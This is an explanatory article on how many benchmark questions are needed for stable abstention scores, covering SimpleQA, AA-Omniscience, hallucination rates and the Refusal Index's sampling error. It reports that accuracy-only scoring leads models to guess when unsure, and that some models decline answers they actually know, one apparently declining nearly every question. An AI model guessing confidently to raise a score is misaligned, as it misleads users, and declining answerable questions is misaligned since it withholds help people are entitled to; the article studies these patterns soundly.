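# How many questions a factual benchmark needs for a stable abstention score

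## What an abstention score is and why its stability is in question

An abstention score measures how often, or how well, a language model declines questions it cannot answer from what it knows. Many factual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, now report such scores alongside the share of correct answers.

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that the AI company OpenAI released in October 2024. One of its questions is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives sample responses for each of three grades. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and so is a response that names van Dijk while admitting some doubt, because it still contradicts the correct answer. "I don't know the answer to that question" and advice to look the match up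 online both count as not attempted, which is also called abstention or declining.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" more broadly, to include a model's refusal of a harmful request or of a question that nobody could answer. SimpleQA's questions are all harmless and answerable, so a declined question there mostly reflects missing knowledge or confidence.

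Benchmarks should count abstentions separately from wrong answers because, if only correct answers earn points, a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both score zero, and guessing carries no penalty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. It has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it names a date and no chance if it declines, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) states formally that guessing is a dominant strategy when only correct answers count, meaning that declining never does better. Most benchmarks still work this way. The preprint of that work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only WildBench gave any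 credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. OpenAI's newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

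### The scores and their formulas

A model answers a share *c* of all questions correctly, answers a share *i* wrongly and declines a share *r*. These shares add up to 1, and every score in the table below is calculated from them. The last two columns give the scores for the two OpenAI models.

| Score | Formula | In words | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer rate | *c* | Correct answers divided by all questions | 24% | 22% |
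| Wrong-answer rate | *i* | Wrong answers divided by all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | *r* | Declined questions divided by all questions | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy when answering | *c*/(1 − *r*) | Correct answers divided by questions the model tried to answer | 24% | 46% |
| F-score | 2*c*/(2 − *r*) | Harmonic mean of correct-answer rate and accuracy when answering | 24% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | *i*/(1 − *c*) | Wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
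| Net score | *c* − *i* | Correct-answer rate minus wrong-answer rate | −51 points | −4 points |

The same scores go by several names. The SimpleQA paper calls accuracy when answering "correct given attempted", while the survey by Wen and colleagues calls it "reliable accuracy" and calls the net score "effective reliability". "Hallucination rate" can be confusing because it has two definitions. OpenAI uses it for the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The definition in the table gives the same model 33% because it leaves out the questions the model got right.

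The F-score comes from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA. They wanted a single number that rewards both answering many questions and being right when answering, but they pointed out that it leaves a loophole for guessing. By the formula, another guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 30% therefore gains on average from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right.

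Wei and colleagues suggested a penalty for wrong answers to close the loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A guess with chance *q* of being right then earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if *q* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and its total is positive only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, which none of the models they tested achieved. The net score is the case where *L* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold arguably better than the usual one of zero but not right for every use, and they propose stating the penalty in the question.

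In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark they built for the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its main measure is the net score, multiplied by 100 so that it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate in the table also comes from this paper. Their grading has a fourth category, for answers that are right but not precise enough. Such an answer adds nothing to the net score. In the hallucination rate, it counts as a question not answered correctly but not as a wrong answer, just as a declined question does. They acknowledge it is odd that a model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

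Which model ranks best can depend on the score used. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest correct-answer rate, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

### What the three counts leave out

None of these scores measures whether a model declines the questions it would have answered wrongly. Two models could each face 1,000 questions, answer 400 correctly and 300 wrongly, and decline 300, which would give them identical values in every row of the table. If both then had to answer the questions they declined, one might get all 300 wrong. That model was right to decline those questions, though it should also have declined the 300 it answered wrongly. The other might get 171 of its 300 right, or 57%, which is also its success rate on the questions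 it chose to answer, so it did no better than if it had picked the questions to decline at random.

The 171 questions are false abstentions, which the model declined but answered correctly when forced to answer. No combination of *c*, *i* and *r* can identify them, because only the forced answers contain that information.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, proposed the Refusal Index to fill this gap. The index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting that question wrong. They estimate it by running the benchmark once normally and then forcing answers to the declined questions. A value of 1 means that, of any two questions, the model is more likely to decline the one it is more likely to get wrong. A value of 0 means that the model has no tendency to decline the questions it is more likely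 to get wrong. In the example, the first model would get the highest possible score and the lottery model would score about 0.

### How far chance can move a score

Any of these numbers would have been somewhat different with other questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the usual approach to this, which is to treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool. The score on the sample is then an estimate of the score on the whole pool.

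For SimpleQA, the pool is every question that its writers might have produced under the same rules. One rule was that a question could be included only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. So a SimpleQA score estimates how a model does on questions selected to be hard, and is a much weaker guide to how it does on factual questions in general. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of performance on questions selected this way.

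A weighted coin can illustrate the three measures of precision that matter here. If the coin lands heads 20% of the time, 100 tosses will often produce more or fewer than 20 heads. Over many sets of 100 tosses, the counts scatter around 20 with a typical distance of 4. This typical distance is the **standard error**. As a share of the tosses, it is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

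A **95% confidence interval** extends about two standard errors to each side of the measured result. If a coin lands heads 20 times in 100 tosses, the measured rate is 20% and the interval runs from about 12% to 28%. If the 100 tosses were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the coin's true rate of heads.

The **coefficient of variation** is the standard error as a fraction of the score, so here it is 4/20, or 0.2. With 400 tosses instead of 100, the standard error halves to 2 points and the coefficient of variation falls to 0.1.

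The abstention rate of a model that declines one question in five behaves like the share of heads from a coin that lands heads one time in five, with each question as a toss.

The coefficient of variation can mislead because it depends on which outcome is counted. If we count tails instead of heads, the score is 80% and the standard error is still 4 points, but the coefficient of variation drops to 0.05. The result looks four times as precise, even though the tosses are the same. The ratio is not useful for a score that can be zero or negative, such as the net score. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a net score of −4, and dividing by a number that close to zero makes almost any error look very large.

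Benchmark results often come without any of these figures. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models statistically, criticizes the field for mostly treating scores as exact measurements and notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is frequently within the noise. The number of questions needed can vary widely, even for the same two models. Fifty questions would be enough to see that the two OpenAI models differ in abstention rate, where they are 51 points apart, but it takes thousands to be reasonably sure which has the higher correct-answer rate, where the gap is 2 points.

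According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original, and each model is run on them once. Two of the resulting scores count toward the Intelligence Index, the company's general ranking of models. The correct-answer rate makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. If scores that depend on abstention need more questions than the correct-answer rate does, a set large enough for the correct-answer rate may be too small for the hallucination rate.

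### The claim that abstention is a weak signal

Knowledge-aware refusal is a model's ability to decline the factual questions it does not know while still answering the ones it does. The suspicion that abstention needs more questions comes from the limitations section of a paper by Pan and colleagues. They write that knowledge-aware refusal is "a relatively weak signal compared to metrics like correct answer rate", and that stable Refusal Index scores therefore require larger datasets.

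In the same paper, Pan and colleagues describe the Refusal Index as stable across prompts. They gave models four prompts, ranging from mildly to very cautious, and the index changed less from prompt to prompt than the other scores did. This doesn't contradict the limitation, which concerns what happens when there are fewer questions. A score can easily hold steady when the instructions change and still vary widely on small samples.

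The claim about a weak signal could mean that the abstention rate itself is unstable, so a benchmark needs an unusually large number of questions just to establish how often a model declines to answer. It could also mean that the rate is stable but the link between declining and being wrong is hard to measure.

The wording supports the reading about the link, since the sentence names the Refusal Index, which measures only that link. There is also little reason to expect the abstention rate to be unstable. Like the correct-answer rate, it is a share of all questions, and every question contributes one yes or no to it. The confidence intervals that Pan and colleagues publish fit this, since they are narrow for the abstention rate and several times wider for the index.

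Judging a model also depends on this link. Anyone can raise an abstention rate by adding a line to the prompt that tells the model to be careful, but Pan and colleagues point out that this need not make the model any better at identifying the questions it would get wrong. A hospital or law firm choosing between the two imaginary models above could measure their abstention rates quite accurately and find the same 30% for both. It would still want to know whether the questions each model declines are the ones it would have got wrong.

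## How precise each score is for a given number of questions

An abstention rate is exactly as precise as a correct-answer rate with the same value, but scores that use only some of the questions are less precise. The hallucination rate excludes every question the model got right, so if a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, its hallucination rate is based on only the other 100.

To put numbers on this, suppose that a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 600 correctly and 270 wrongly, and declines the other 130.

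### Shares of all questions

The correct-answer rate is an average in which each correct answer counts as 1 and everything else as 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the standard error of any such average as √(variance/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions and the variance measures how much the points differ from question to question. The variance equals the average of the squared points minus the square of the average. Squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing, so if the rate is *p*, the average of the squared points is also *p*. The variance is then *p* − *p*², which is the same as *p*(1 − *p*), and the standard error is

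√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This is the formula for the weighted coin. It gives √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000) = 0.015 for the model's correct-answer rate, or 1.5 percentage points. For the abstention rate, each declined question counts as 1 instead, which gives √(0.13 × 0.87/1,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 points.

The formula uses only the rate and the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the error is largest, at 1.6 points, when the rate is 50%, and it shrinks as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. The abstention rate has the smaller error here only because 13% is further from 50% than 60% is.

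The coefficient of variation is about 0.08 for the abstention rate and less than 0.03 for the correct-answer rate. The abstention rate looks three times as noisy only because the model rarely declines to answer, and a correct-answer rate of 13% would look just as noisy.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent. If several questions come from the same text, a model that gets one right will tend to get the others right too, and the simple formula will make the score look more precise than it is. For DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculated a standard error of 0.44 with the simple formula and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. Abstention rates have the same problem if a model tends to decline related questions together.

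### Scores that use only some of the questions

Accuracy when answering, *A*, is also a share, but only of the questions the model tried to answer. The model got 600 of its 870 attempts right, or 69.0%. The number of attempts is *n*(1 − *r*), so the standard error is

√(*A*(1 − *A*)/(*n*(1 − *r*)))

which comes to 1.6 points. Leaving out the 130 declined questions therefore costs very little precision.

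The hallucination rate, *H*, leaves out the 600 correct answers instead. Of the remaining 400 questions, the model answered 270 wrongly, which gives a rate of 67.5%. The number of questions that count is now *n*(1 − *c*), and the standard error is

√(*H*(1 − *H*)/(*n*(1 − *c*)))

or 2.3 points. If all 1,000 questions had counted, a rate of 67.5% would have had an error of only 1.5 points.

Another set of 1,000 questions would probably not produce exactly 870 attempts or 400 questions without a correct answer. The two formulas stay the same when we allow for this extra variation, at least when the counts are reasonably large.

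### The net score and the F-score

For the net score, a correct answer counts as 1, a declined question as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. The average is *c* − *i*, or 0.33. Squaring turns both 1 and −1 into 1, so the average of the squared points is *c* + *i*, or 0.87. The standard error is therefore

√((*c* + *i* − (*c* − *i*)²)/*n*)

which is 0.028, or 2.8 points. That is nearly double the error of the correct-answer rate, but the net score runs from −100 to 100, a scale that is twice as long. Relative to the length of the scale, the two are about equally precise.

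The formula for ordinary shares is wrong for the net score. It puts the error at 1.5 points, about half the correct value, and for a negative net score it requires the square root of a negative number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* criticizes the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models for using this formula on scores that allow partial credit between 0 and 1. For those scores, the formula tends to overestimate the error.

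The F-score, *F*, is 2*c*/(2 − *r*), or 64.2% for this model. It isn't a simple average, so calculating its error requires the delta method. This method works out how much *F* changes when *c* or *r* changes slightly, then combines those changes with the errors of *c* and *r*.

If one wrong answer became correct, *c* would rise by 0.1 points and the F-score by 0.107 points. If the model declined that question instead, *r* would rise by 0.1 points but the F-score by only 0.034 points. The F-score therefore depends mostly on the correct-answer rate. Multiplying the effect per point of *c* and *r* by their standard errors gives contributions of about 1.7 and 0.4 points to the F-score's uncertainty.

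These two contributions partly cancel. A declined question can't count as correct, so a sample with unusually many declined questions tends to have fewer correct answers. After allowing for this, the F-score's standard error is 1.5 points.

The delta method is an approximation that works well when the errors are small. The usual alternative is bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the benchmark's questions and recalculates the score each time. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bootstrapping is unnecessary for plain averages and should be reserved for complicated scores or sampling schemes.

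### Why the same benchmark becomes less precise as models improve

Suppose a better model takes the same 1,000 questions and gets 900 right and 70 wrong, and declines 30. A third, extremely cautious model gets 20 right and 10 wrong, and declines 970. The table gives each model's net score in points and its other scores as percentages, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Score | Formula for the standard error | Original model | Better model | Cautious model |
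|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer rate | √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*) | 60.0 (1.5) | 90.0 (0.9) | 2.0 (0.4) |
| Wrong-answer rate | √(*i*(1 − *i*)/*n*) | 27.0 (1.4) | 7.0 (0.8) | 1.0 (0.3) |
| Abstention rate | √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) | 13.0 (1.1) | 3.0 (0.5) | 97.0 (0.5) |
| Accuracy when answering | √(*A*(1 − *A*)/(*n*(1 − *r*))) | 69.0 (1.6) | 92.8 (0.8) | 66.7 (8.6) |
| F-score | √((*c*(1 − *F*)² + *iF*² + *rF*²/4)/*n*)/(1 − *r*/2) | 64.2 (1.5) | 91.4 (0.9) | 3.9 (0.8) |
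| Hallucination rate | √(*H*(1 − *H*)/(*n*(1 − *c*))) | 67.5 (2.3) | 70.0 (4.6) | 1.0 (0.3) |
| Net score | √((*c* + *i* − (*c* − *i*)²)/*n*) | 33.0 (2.8) | 83.0 (1.7) | 1.0 (0.5) |

The Refusal Index has no formula this short, and its error is usually much larger.

For the better model, every score becomes more precise except the hallucination rate, whose error doubles because it now comes from only 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 61% to 79%, which easily includes the original model's rate of 67.5%. The benchmark can show very clearly that the better model knows more, but not whether it is more or less likely than the original to guess when it doesn't know.

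A fixed benchmark therefore measures the hallucination rate less precisely as models improve. If a later model got 975 questions right, only 25 would be left, and a hallucination rate of around 70% would have a standard error of about 9 points. Reducing the better model's error to 2.3 points would take nearly four times as many questions of the same difficulty. Harder questions would also help, since the model would get fewer of them right, but the score would describe the model's behavior on a different kind of question.

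Someone who mainly wants to know how often a model gives false answers can avoid the problem by using the wrong-answer rate. For the better model, it is 7.0%, with an error of 0.8 points. But the wrong-answer rate doesn't separate what a model knows from how it behaves when it doesn't know, which the hallucination rate is meant to do.

The cautious model's hallucination rate is very low and looks very precise. But its accuracy when answering is based on only 30 attempts, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 84%, and even that interval is rough.

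MiniCPM5-1B probably got the lowest hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard for the original 6,000-question version by declining nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues listed its rate as 1%, and the next lowest as 12%. A rate of 1% means that when the model didn't give a correct answer, it almost always declined or gave a partly correct one. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, which is very small for a language model, so it is unlikely to have known many of the answers.

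Jackson and colleagues found that even the most cautious of the 36 models in the original paper attempted 42% of the questions, or about 2,500. That is enough to measure accuracy when answering with a standard error of at most 1 percentage point.

### The current version of AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced AA-Omniscience v1.1 on October 27, 2026. The company cut the benchmark from 6,000 questions to 3,000 by removing "saturated" questions, which models had largely stopped getting wrong, and 600 questions it had published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

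The table below shows four models' results on v1.1, with standard errors in parentheses, calculated from the formulas above on the assumption that questions are independent. The scores for the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the model's other two scores.

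| Model | Correct-answer rate | Questions without a correct answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% (0.9) | 960 | about 69% (1.5) | 46 (1.5) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% (0.9) | about 1,040 | 50% (1.6) | 48 (1.4) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% (0.9) | 1,260 | 11% (0.9) | 54 (1.1) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% (0.9) | 1,560 | 4% (0.5) | 46 (1.0) |

The correct-answer rate has an error of 0.9 points for all four models. The hallucination rate has nearly twice that error for the two Claude models. For the Gemini models, the hallucination rate has no more error than the correct-answer rate, partly because more questions count toward it but mostly because it is so close to zero. The differences in hallucination rate between these models are far too large to be sampling error.

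Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Argon's is more precise. Argon declines many more questions, so its points vary less from question to question. Claude Opus 5.5 is 2 points ahead of both, which isn't enough to be confident that it would lead on a new set of questions.

These results are slightly out of date. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for correct answers and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Both presumably scored above Claude Fable 5.1's 68%, which would leave fewer than 960 questions for calculating their hallucination rates.

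The number of usable questions for the most knowledgeable models has fallen sharply in a year. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025, the highest correct-answer rate was 39%, which left 3,660 of the 6,000 questions usable. Grok 4, one of the two models with that score, had a hallucination rate of 64%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 67% on the same version, according to Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, which left 1,980 usable questions and a standard error of about 1 point. On v1.1, the same model has 960 usable questions and a standard error of 1.5 points.

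Removing saturated questions didn't have to cause that last drop. Removing a question that a model answers correctly doesn't change the model's hallucination rate. If Artificial Analysis had removed only questions that Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly, the 1,980 questions it didn't answer correctly would all have remained, and its correct-answer rate would have fallen to 34%. Instead, that rate stayed about the same, so the new set has only about half as many such questions.

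Changing the questions can also move a score much further than sampling error would. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate for that model of 15% on the original version and 4% on v1.1, a gap of more than ten standard errors. GPT-6 Astra's rate only went from 51% to 50% over the same period. This may be because a cautious model makes few mistakes of its own, so flawed questions account for a larger share of the answers graded as wrong. Whatever the cause, the standard error doesn't cover this shift, because the pool of questions changed.

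For the company's Intelligence Index, 3,000 questions are enough for both scores. The hallucination rate has half the weight of the correct-answer rate, which roughly makes up for its larger error. For Claude Opus 5.5, one standard error in either score moves the index by less than a tenth of a point.

Scores are less precise when the benchmark is split by subject. Artificial Analysis also compares models' net scores within each of the benchmark's six domains, which average 500 questions each. For a model like Claude Fable 5.1, both the net score and the hallucination rate would have a standard error of nearly 4 points in a domain of that size. The 42 topics average about 71 questions each. The model would fail to answer about 23 of those correctly, so its hallucination rate for a single topic would have a standard error of about 10 points.

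## Why the link between declining and being wrong is hard to estimate

The scores in the previous section come from a single run of a benchmark. Measuring the link between declining and being wrong also requires forced answers from a second run. The result depends mostly on the false abstentions, which are a small group of questions.

### Declining more is not the same as declining better

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as multiple choice with four options. When the model had to pick an answer, it got 63.7% right. The researchers then added a fifth option for declining and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%.

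GPT-4o declined 566 questions, more than the 363 it had got wrong when forced to answer, but it still gave 134 wrong answers. If its answers would have been the same both times, about 337 of the declined questions, or 60%, were false abstentions. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it also included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues changed the abstention rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B without changing the prompt, by adding a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the model's internal activations. The abstention rate rose from 7.0% with the strongest push toward confidence to 66.5% with the strongest push away from it. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 53.7% to 59.2%.

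Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how readily someone says yes (the criterion) from how well they tell two kinds of case apart (*d*′, or "d-prime"). *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies this to AI agents that should carry out some tasks and decline others. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, the criterion moved from 0.49 to 0.76, meaning the newer generation was more inclined to act, while *d*′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same method for refusals of unsafe requests, and finds that system prompts affect how readily models refuse more than how well they tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

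An abstention rate mixes the two together. The Refusal Index is an attempt to measure only the second.

### Calculating the Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues first let the model answer or decline each question. They then give it only the questions it declined, tell it that it must always answer, and show it ten examples that each contain an answer. If the model declines again, they grade the response as wrong. For the questions it answered the first time, they keep the original grade.

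Each question falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model declined it and whether the model's answer, forced or not, was wrong. Suppose a model declines 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 70 of those wrong when forced to answer. Of the 900 it chose to answer, it gets 450 wrong. The results below are calculated from these invented counts.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
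| Declined, then forced to answer | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Answered the first time | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

The abstention rate *r* is 10%. The forced error rate *m*, the share of all questions the model gets wrong when it has to answer every one, is 52%. If declining were unrelated to being wrong, the model would get about 52 of the 100 declined questions wrong when it had to answer them. It actually gets 70 wrong, so there is some link.

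To calculate a correlation from those 18 extra questions, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to decline it and one for the model's chance of getting it wrong. They convert both to a scale on which the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model declines a question when the first score is above a threshold *a*, and gets it wrong when the second is above a threshold *b*.

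The totals determine the thresholds. The model declines 10% of the questions, so *a* is 1.28, the point where the top 10% of a normal distribution starts. It gets 52% wrong, so *b* is −0.05, just below the middle.

The only remaining unknown is the correlation between the two scores, *ρ* (rho). For any value of *ρ*, the bivariate normal distribution gives the expected share of questions in each of the four groups. Pan and colleagues choose the value that makes the observed counts most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate). Here, a correlation of 0 would put 52 questions in the group that is both declined and wrong, and a correlation of 0.26 would put 70 there, so the estimate is 0.26. Statisticians have used this measure, called a tetrachoric correlation, since around 1900.

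The last step converts *ρ* to a correlation between ranks:

Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2)

This changes the number very little. A *ρ* of 0.26 becomes an index of 0.25, and a *ρ* of 0.5 becomes 0.48.

A model that never declines has no Refusal Index, because there are no declined questions to compare with the others. *Tetrachoric Correlations and the Pearson Package* (De Leeuw, 2009) lists the correlation in this case as undetermined. Pan and colleagues' published code instead returns 0, which is also the score of a model that declines at random. Anyone using the code should check the abstention rate before interpreting a zero.

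### How well the normal model is supported

The hidden scores don't have to be related the way a bivariate normal distribution assumes. For example, the link could be stronger among the questions the model is most inclined to decline. A copula is a formula for how two scores are related, whatever the distribution of each one. Pan and colleagues compared the normal copula with three others, using tables like the one above from 16 models with four prompts each.

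Of the four copulas, the normal fit best, with an average log-likelihood of −1,832 (closer to zero is better), against −1,859 for Student's *t*, −2,087 for Gumbel and −2,200 for Clayton. Student's *t* also needs an extra parameter. On a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, the normal copula beat Gumbel in 62% of cases and Clayton in 65%, with ties counting as half.

This is weaker support than it looks. Once its totals are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number, such as the 70 in the example. De Leeuw shows that if none of the four groups is empty, exactly one *ρ* reproduces the table perfectly. The other three copulas can also reproduce any table with a positive link, since each has a parameter that can make the link as weak or strong as needed. All four should therefore fit those tables equally well. The differences Pan and colleagues found probably come from tables with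 an empty group or a negative link, or from details of how they fitted the copulas.

The index's stability across prompts is better evidence for the normal model. Four prompts give four tables for the same language model, each with a different abstention rate, and a single value of *ρ* need not fit them all. The index changed relatively little between prompts, so the normal model seems to be a reasonable description at least over that range of abstention rates.

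If the normal model is wrong, the index could be wrong too, however many questions there are. In *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*, Moss and Grønneberg (2023) found that without an assumption about the copula, the range of correlations compatible with such tables is too wide to be informative, even when each score has ten categories instead of two. By their formula, the table above is compatible with any rank correlation from −0.90 to 0.96.

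The ends of that range are far-fetched. A value of −0.90 would require the questions the model got right to be the ones it came closest to declining. But the standard errors below assume the normal model is correct, so they leave out this uncertainty. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) similarly calls the tetrachoric correlation an unnatural measure unless the two yes-or-no variables really do reflect underlying variables that are at least roughly normal.

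### How large the sampling error is

If a model's declining has no link to being wrong, the true correlation is 0, but an estimate from a sample of questions will usually be somewhat above or below 0.

If declining and being wrong are unrelated, the share of questions that are both declined and wrong should be *rm*. A weak correlation *ρ* raises that share by about *ρ* × *f*(*a*) × *f*(*b*), where *f* is the height of the bell curve at each threshold. With the thresholds from the example, *f*(*a*) is 0.175 and *f*(*b*) is 0.398, so their product is about 0.07. A correlation of 0.1 therefore adds only about 0.7% of the questions to this group, or 7 out of 1,000.

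Chance alone moves the number by nearly as much. With no link, the gap between the observed share and the share expected from the totals has a variance of *r*(1 − *r*)*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*. For 1,000 questions, that is a typical difference of 4.7 questions. Dividing this variance by the square of *f*(*a*)*f*(*b*) gives the variance of *ρ*:

*r*(1 − *r*)*m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* *f*(*a*)² *f*(*b*)²)

*On the Mean and Variance of the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient* (Brown and Benedetti, 1977) gives the same formula in terms of counts. In the example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.068.

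The formula gives its lowest variance, 2.47/*n*, when the model declines half the questions and gets half of them wrong. If both hidden scores could be measured directly, the variance of an ordinary correlation would be about 1/*n*. So even in the best case, a benchmark that records only a yes or no for each score needs about two and a half times as many questions for the same precision.

The variance grows as either rate approaches 0% or 100%. The table below gives the variance multiplied by *n*, with the standard error for 1,000 questions in parentheses.

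| Abstention rate | Forced error rate of 50% | Forced error rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 (0.050) | 4.6 (0.068) |
| 20% | 3.2 (0.057) | 6.0 (0.077) |
| 10% | 4.6 (0.068) | 8.5 (0.092) |
| 5% | 7.0 (0.084) | 13.0 (0.114) |
| 2% | 13.1 (0.115) | 24.4 (0.156) |

The figures are the same for abstention rates of 5% and 95%, and for forced error rates of 10% and 90%. A model that declines very rarely or almost always has a precise abstention rate but an imprecise Refusal Index.

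When there is a link, the formula is longer, but the result is often similar. De Leeuw's general version gives a standard error of 0.066 for the example's *ρ* of 0.26. After the conversion to ranks, the Refusal Index is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.063 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.37. Forced accuracy on the same 1,000 questions is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.016.

An example in the manual for *tetrachoric*, a command in the statistics package Stata, gives a standard error of similar size. The example simulates 1,000 pairs of numbers with a true correlation of 0.4, then keeps only whether each number is above zero. The estimated correlation is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.079. The standard error would have been about 0.027 using the original numbers.

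For the model in the example, reaching a coefficient of variation of 0.1 would take about 6,350 questions for the Refusal Index and about 110 for forced accuracy, a ratio of nearly 60. The index's error is four times as large, which alone would require 16 times as many questions. The rest of the gap arises only because the coefficient of variation divides the error by the score, and the index is the smaller score.

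The Refusal Index also has a longer scale, from −1 to 1. As a share of scale length, its error is only twice that of forced accuracy. But the SimpleQA scores that Pan and colleagues report all lie between 0.12 and 0.52, so an error of 0.063 is large compared with the differences between those models.

### The influence of false abstentions

Only 30 of the 1,000 questions in the example are false abstentions, but they account for nearly three-fifths of the variance of the Refusal Index. The next table shows why. Its third column gives the change in the index from adding one question of each kind, derived from formulas in de Leeuw's paper.

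| Kind of question | Number | Effect of one more on the index | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, wrong when forced | 70 | +0.0043 | 32% |
| Declined, right when forced (false abstention) | 30 | −0.0088 | 58% |
| Answered, wrong | 450 | −0.0007 | 5% |
| Answered, right | 450 | +0.0006 | 4% |

Each group's share of the variance comes from squaring the effect of one question and multiplying by the number of questions in the group. Wrong answers that the model chose to give are 15 times as common as false abstentions, but a false abstention has about 13 times the effect, so it contributes more than 160 times as much to the variance. Together, the 100 declined questions supply about 90% of the variance.

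The effects are this uneven because the index compares the declined questions with the answered ones. The error rate of the 900 answered questions is already well known, and another question hardly changes it. The declined group has only 100 questions, so one more false abstention lowers its error rate noticeably. One more wrong answer in that group would raise the rate by less, because most of the group is already wrong.

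A few questions can therefore change the result a lot. If the forced answers to five of the 30 false abstentions had been wrong, the Refusal Index would rise from 0.25 to 0.32, while forced accuracy would only fall from 48.0% to 47.5%. If five of the wrong answers in the answered group had been right, the index would rise by less than 0.01.

This makes the rule about repeated declining more important than it seems. Pan and colleagues say that most models rarely decline in the second pass. But if a model declined just five questions there that it could have answered, grading those responses as wrong would produce the jump to 0.32.

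With fewer questions, there can be so few false abstentions that the standard error itself is unreliable. Brown and Benedetti calculated how the estimated correlation behaves for a range of small tables and found substantial bias when the smallest of the four groups had an expected count below 5. They recommended using the usual standard errors only when that count is at least 10, or at least 5 if the totals are evenly split. A benchmark of 100 questions would give the model in the example about three false abstentions.

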